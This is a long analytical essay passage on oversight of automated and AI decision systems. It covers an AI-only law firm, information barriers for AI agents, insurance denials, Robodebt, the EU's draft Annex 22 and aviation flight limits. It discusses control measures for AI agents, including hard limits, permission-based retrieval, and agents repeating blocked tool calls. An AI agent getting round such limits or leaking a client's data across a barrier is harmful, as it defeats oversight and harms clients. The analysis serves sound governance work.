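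Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how the firm's system handles an unpaid invoice. A plumber, for example, uploads the invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the legal time limit has passed, looks for signs that the debtor is insolvent, and advises whether the plumber has a claim. It then drafts a letter, and the plumber reviews the facts before it goes out. If the debtor replies, the system asks the plumber for any missing information and drafts a response. It can then issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor doesn't defend it, and prepare the documents for trial.

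#### Limits, approvals and checks

Garfield's most important limit is that its system cannot propose case law. The SRA checked this before authorising the firm because invented cases are a well-known risk. Garfield loses little by leaving case law out, since most small debt claims depend on facts such as whether the customer received the work.

That limit alone would not have prevented the mistake at Pinsent Masons, where the AI invented a procedural rule. Garfield has a second safeguard against this. Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that the language model works within a fixed rule-based system that has overall control. The developers built that system to follow the court's procedural rules, so it does not rely on a language model to supply them. A mistake in the developers' version of a rule would still affect every claim that used it.

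The client must approve every step. This is a good check on facts, because a plumber, for example, knows whether a customer paid half the bill in cash. But it does little to catch legal errors, because a client can trust false citations, as the client in the Qatar case did with complete confidence in his invented authorities.

Lawyers provide the remaining check, and the SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces. At launch, Young was checking all its output himself. The Law Society Gazette noted that this would not be viable if the business grew, and he planned to move to sampling based on risk. But in April 2026 he told Thomas that a lawyer still checked every document written with a language model before the firm issued it.

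Young also said that lawyers rarely needed to change anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right, but lawyers can also make few corrections because they review carelessly, and Young has a commercial interest in removing the cost of review. His argument would be stronger if he published how many planted errors his lawyers and his system each caught.

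#### The first trial

In May 2026 Garfield client Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, won at trial over nearly £7,000 owed by a hospitality business. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reports that Garfield's system drafted the court documents, witness statements and trial bundle for about £400, and a human barrister argued the case in a three-hour hearing. The judge also dismissed the business's counterclaim, according to Irish Legal News' *AI law firm wins first court case after landmark trial*.

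Robbie writes that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial, which is hard to reconcile with what Young had told Thomas a month earlier. The win is evidence for AI with review if a lawyer checked each document, but for the system alone if nobody did. A single win cannot establish how often Garfield makes mistakes, but it shows that the service can take a contested claim to trial at a price that makes a £7,000 debt worth pursuing.

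Other firms have since combined automation and human judgement in different ways. LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, applies fixed rules to immigration cases and flags questions of judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible, for a person. By November it had completed its first case for a consumer, a Swiss national who obtained a UK visa (Rose, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, 2026). A lawyer whom Thomas interviewed warned that such a system may fail to recognise that a client's facts fall under an exception nobody encoded. Conclusive Legal, a litigation firm that launched the same month, uses AI but calls itself "human first" (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026).

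### Keeping clients' secrets apart

In legal work, human review helps least with confidentiality, because a reviewer usually can't undo a disclosure. An English immigration tribunal warned in 2026 that putting a client's letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. That overstates what happens technically, since other users can't simply look the letters up, but the legal risk is still serious. The SRA warns that the client may permanently lose legal professional privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of court. Firms can block public AI tools on their own computers and provide an approved one, although staff could still use public tools on their phones.

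Firms must also protect clients from one another. Suppose a law firm once advised a supplier on the lowest price it would accept, and another team now advises a customer negotiating with that supplier. The firm needs an information barrier, a set of controls that keeps the first team's knowledge from the second. Firms built these barriers with locked rooms and separate staff long before they used software. Now the document system usually holds a list of who may open each client's files and blocks everyone else, much like the table of permissions that Anderson drew in 1972.

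English courts expect information barriers to work without relying on good intentions. In 1998 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, stopped the accountants KPMG from investigating matters that involved a former client, Prince Jefri Bolkiah of Brunei. KPMG had set up a barrier specifically for the investigation, but its staff worked closely together and moved between teams. The judges were not satisfied that KPMG had removed any real risk of disclosure.

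An agent that can search all of a firm's files creates such a risk. A lawyer on the customer's team might ask it for an opening offer, and it might suggest £80 a unit because it has read the supplier's old file. The lawyer has not opened a forbidden document and may not realise where the figure came from. The ABA's Opinion 512 similarly warns that a tool that learns from one client's information could reveal it to lawyers on the other side of a barrier.

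The best protection is to limit what the agent can read. When a lawyer asks a question, the software should search only the files that lawyer may open and exclude the rest before the model receives any text. Telling the model to ignore the supplier's file would be much weaker, for the same reasons as any other rule in a prompt. The agent also needs a separate memory for each client, or it could learn the price while helping the first team and repeat it to the second.

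Existing mistakes in the permissions then become more dangerous. The supplier's pricing note, if saved in a folder open to the whole firm, might have sat unread for years because nobody on the other team knew to look for it, but an agent could find it in seconds. Firms therefore need to correct their permissions before connecting an agent to their files.

A human reviewer is a poor substitute for these controls. A member of the customer's team who checked the agent's answer would learn the supplier's price by reading it. Someone outside both teams could check the answer first, but they would have to know both clients' secrets to recognise a leak. A firm can test the barrier more safely by adding an invented detail, such as a project name, to one client's files and asking the agent about it from the other team's account.

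## Insurance, public benefits, drug manufacturing and aviation

Health insurers, benefit agencies, drug makers and aircraft designers have also had to decide how much to leave to software, some of them decades before AI agents existed. Their experience tests whether the properties used to sort payment cases, such as reversibility and whether anyone can write a correct rule, are useful in other sectors.

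### Insurance: who may refuse care

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, and may refuse it if they consider the treatment medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request on those grounds. That clinician must consider the patient's medical history and the treating doctor's recommendation. The law took effect in January 2025.

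The law firm Reed Smith (2024) notes that California's law goes further than federal guidance on Medicare Advantage, the private version of government health insurance for older people. That guidance lets insurers use AI to assist with decisions as long as professionals take part in judging medical necessity. Reed Smith calls the California law "both prescriptive and vague".

SB 1120 restricts refusals but appears to let insurers have software approve requests. This division is sensible because an insurer that pays for too much treatment has the records and the motive to find its mistake, while a patient may not know that a refusal was wrong.

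#### What the nH Predict lawsuit alleges

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The insurer used nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs in the lawsuit accuse UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth of using the program to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements.

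Accounts differ on what role humans allegedly played in the denials. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) describes denials without human review, while Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* describes a tool that overrode physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

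Even if staff made every decision, they could still have had little freedom to depart from the forecast. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, points to internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if naviHealth applied the target to an average across many patients, it would have discouraged staff from often disagreeing with the program.

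The lawsuit's best-known figure, a 90% "error rate", is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, but nobody would have tested the other 99,800 denials.

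No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract, according to *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025). AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit for AI-Driven* reports that the judge rejected other claims, including insurance bad faith, because they would have drawn the court into matters that the federal Medicare Act regulates. The case therefore depends largely on what UnitedHealth promised. Its plan documents allegedly said clinicians would make coverage decisions, according to *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026). A win for the plaintiffs on that basis would not create a general right to human review.

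Becker's Payer Issues reports that in March 2026 the court granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories of evidence. UnitedHealth then had until 29 April to hand over tens of thousands of documents, Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for gathering evidence and for asking the court to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. The most useful documents would show how often staff departed from the forecast and what happened to those who did.

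Requiring a licensed reviewer may not prevent this kind of problem. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches at about one a second. At that speed, a doctor could sign 1,000 denials in 17 minutes, whereas spending ten minutes on each would take 167 hours. Signing in batches would breach SB 1120's requirement to consider each patient's history, but a regulator could prove it only if the insurer recorded what its doctors opened and how long they spent on it.

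### Public benefits: Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used ordinary software rather than AI to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only a total for the year or for a period of employment. When those records didn't match what someone had reported, the system prompted them to explain the difference. If they didn't supply payslips or other evidence, it spread the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

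The average is correct only for someone with steady earnings. Suppose a student has a casual job at a shop all year. She gets no shifts for the first 13 fortnights and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then earns A$26,000 in the second half of the year and stops claiming. The system would average her earnings to A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and bill her A$5,525 even though she owed nothing.

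The rule was also unlawful. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

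Before Robodebt, government officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for missing records. The automated system began sending about 20,000 notices a week. It left people to find their own payslips, which could be several years old, and used their average income if they didn't reply.

Officers had sometimes averaged income before the scheme began, and their involvement did not make the practice lawful. But they could handle only a limited number of cases, and their enquiries often produced the real figures. Without the officers, averaging became the standard treatment for hundreds of thousands of people.

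Appeals did not correct the rule either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge those decisions in court, but kept applying the rule to everyone else. An appeal body can protect people who haven't appealed only if someone is responsible for changing the software when the body finds a fault.

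### Drug manufacturing: the EU's Annex 22

Inspectors in the EU judge drug factories against guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of inspectorates, proposed adding an annex on AI. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". When they are used for other work, qualified staff must make sure the output is suitable for its purpose.

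For the permitted models, the draft lets a manufacturer do less testing if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then define that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews and monitor the person's performance "like any other manual process". In some cases, staff may have to check every output.

The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If inspectors find 92% of cracked vials, for example, a model that finds 90% would fail. A manufacturer therefore has to measure how well its staff do the job before automating it.

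A fixed output makes a model easier to test, but the output can still be wrong. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari gives the example of a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of production problems. The company's quality team approved each rating. The tool had learned from data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it didn't find the words it associated with danger, so it never rated a problem as high risk. Each rating looked plausible, and the company noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of results.

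The ban on generative AI may not survive. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) received about 1,300 comments on the draft, and industry groups asked it to allow language models in critical work under suitable controls. McGhee (2026) reports in *Innovation and Regulation* that Ib Alstrup, a Danish inspector working on the text, has described three options: keep the ban, allow the models with human review, or allow them with technical limits. Alstrup doubted that people could stay vigilant while reviewing large amounts of output that was usually right.

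In an interview for O'Connell's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EU inspectors' group, said the drafters were considering whether to judge a system by its effect on patients and products instead of by its type of model. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) shows how far the question remains open. For a June workshop, the agency asked experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

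Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. In February, EMA expected to publish the final version by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting give early 2027 as the publication date.

A recent American case shows why drug makers may need both human review and built-in enforcement. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a Michigan manufacturer, describes how the firm used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records without checking that the documents were accurate and lawful. The firm had also distributed drugs without first validating its process, so it had no proof that the process reliably produced what it should. The owner replied that the AI agent had never told her validation was required. The FDA told the firm that if it resumed production, an authorised person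 from its quality unit would have to review and clear anything an agent produced.

AI was only part of the problem, since the firm had many other failings, including insects in the factory and drugs it had not tested for microbes. Human review would have helped only if the reviewer knew the law well enough to notice a missing step. Software could have enforced that step more simply by blocking the release of any batch without a validation record, but a person would still have had to judge whether the validation was any good.

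### Aviation: limits with and without an override

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether pilots should be able to override a limit. On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers carry out the pilots' commands and normally keep the aircraft within set bounds. They prevent an A320 from banking beyond 67 degrees. They also prevent the nose from rising so far that the wings stall and lose lift, however hard the pilot pulls on the control stick.

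Boeing's 777 and 787 also have computers that discourage dangerous manoeuvres, but the pilot can override them. For example, if a pilot banks a 777 beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back. The pilot can keep turning by applying enough force.

Supporters of both companies' approaches can cite individual accidents. In 2009 an A320 lost both engines to a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River in New York. All 155 people on board survived, and US investigators found that the flight limits had let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled out of a steep dive at about 5 g, twice the A320's normal limit of 2.5 g. Supporters of Boeing's approach can argue that a hard limit might have prevented the recovery, but Airbus's supporters can reply that the dive might not have happened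 with its limits in place.

Hard limits also depend on accurate sensors. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false data about the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring at least 110 passengers. When Air France Flight 447 lost reliable speed readings, its computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalls, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft.

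None of this establishes which design is safer. Fatal accidents are so rare that a real difference would be hard to detect. If one design had a fatal accident every 10 million flights and the other every 8 million, 40 million flights with each would produce about four accidents for the first and five for the second. Airlines also differ in their routes, training and maintenance. Airbus's own accident statistics show far fewer fatal losses of control in the newest generation of airliners than in the one before. But that generation includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hard limits from that of soft ones.

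The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, don't settle the question either. Software on those aircraft, which differed in kind from the limits Boeing uses on the 777, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false data from a single sensor. Pilots could counter it, but first they had to work out what was happening and realize they needed to intervene, with several alarms going off at once.

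Flight limits are an imperfect model for controlling AI agents. A bank angle of 67 degrees means the same thing on every flight, but the meaning of "medically necessary" or "fair" can vary from case to case. Flight limits also restrict a trained pilot whose own life is at risk, whereas built-in enforcement restricts software with nothing at stake. A heavy control wheel makes a pilot reconsider, but an agent can repeat a blocked tool call a thousand times without effort. A soft limit may therefore suit the manager supervising an agent, but the agent itself needs a hard limit.

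Refunds and flights also call for different responses to missing data. A refund can wait, but an airliner has to keep flying when its sensors fail, so the Airbus computers give the pilots more freedom.

### Which properties explained the cases

The ability to catch mistakes explained more than any other property. Alstrup's colleagues are considering rules aimed at errors that are serious and hard to detect. Errors at the packaging site fit that description, as do wrongful insurance refusals, which may go unnoticed unless the patient appeals.

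Two of the cases can be explained by whether anyone could write a rule. Software can enforce a limit on bank angle because it can measure the angle, but medical necessity is hard to reduce to a rule because it depends on the patient. That test fails for Robodebt, because income averaging was very easy to code. The government needed to ask whether the software had the facts that determined the benefit.

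Speed mattered only in aviation, where a stall can develop within seconds. Debt notices can wait, as can most refusals of care if the insurer keeps paying in the meantime. The Australian government chose to send 20,000 notices a week, so the volume was a poor reason to remove the officers.

Whether a decision could be reversed was a weak guide to how much checking it needed. Australia refunded the money and insurers can reverse a refusal, but by then people may have gone into debt or left rehabilitation too soon. The size of each loss was also misleading. The unlawful debts averaged about A$4,100 per person, which might not seem to justify much checking, but one faulty rule produced all of them. A firm using a fixed rule should therefore consider the total loss across everyone the rule covers.

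The properties also left out who gains from a mistake. Pilots share the danger with their passengers. The Australian government collected money it was not owed, and an insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses care, so neither has the same reason as a pilot to look for its errors. A bank also gains when it wrongly refuses to refund a fee, so whoever reviews a sample of its refusals should not benefit from the savings.
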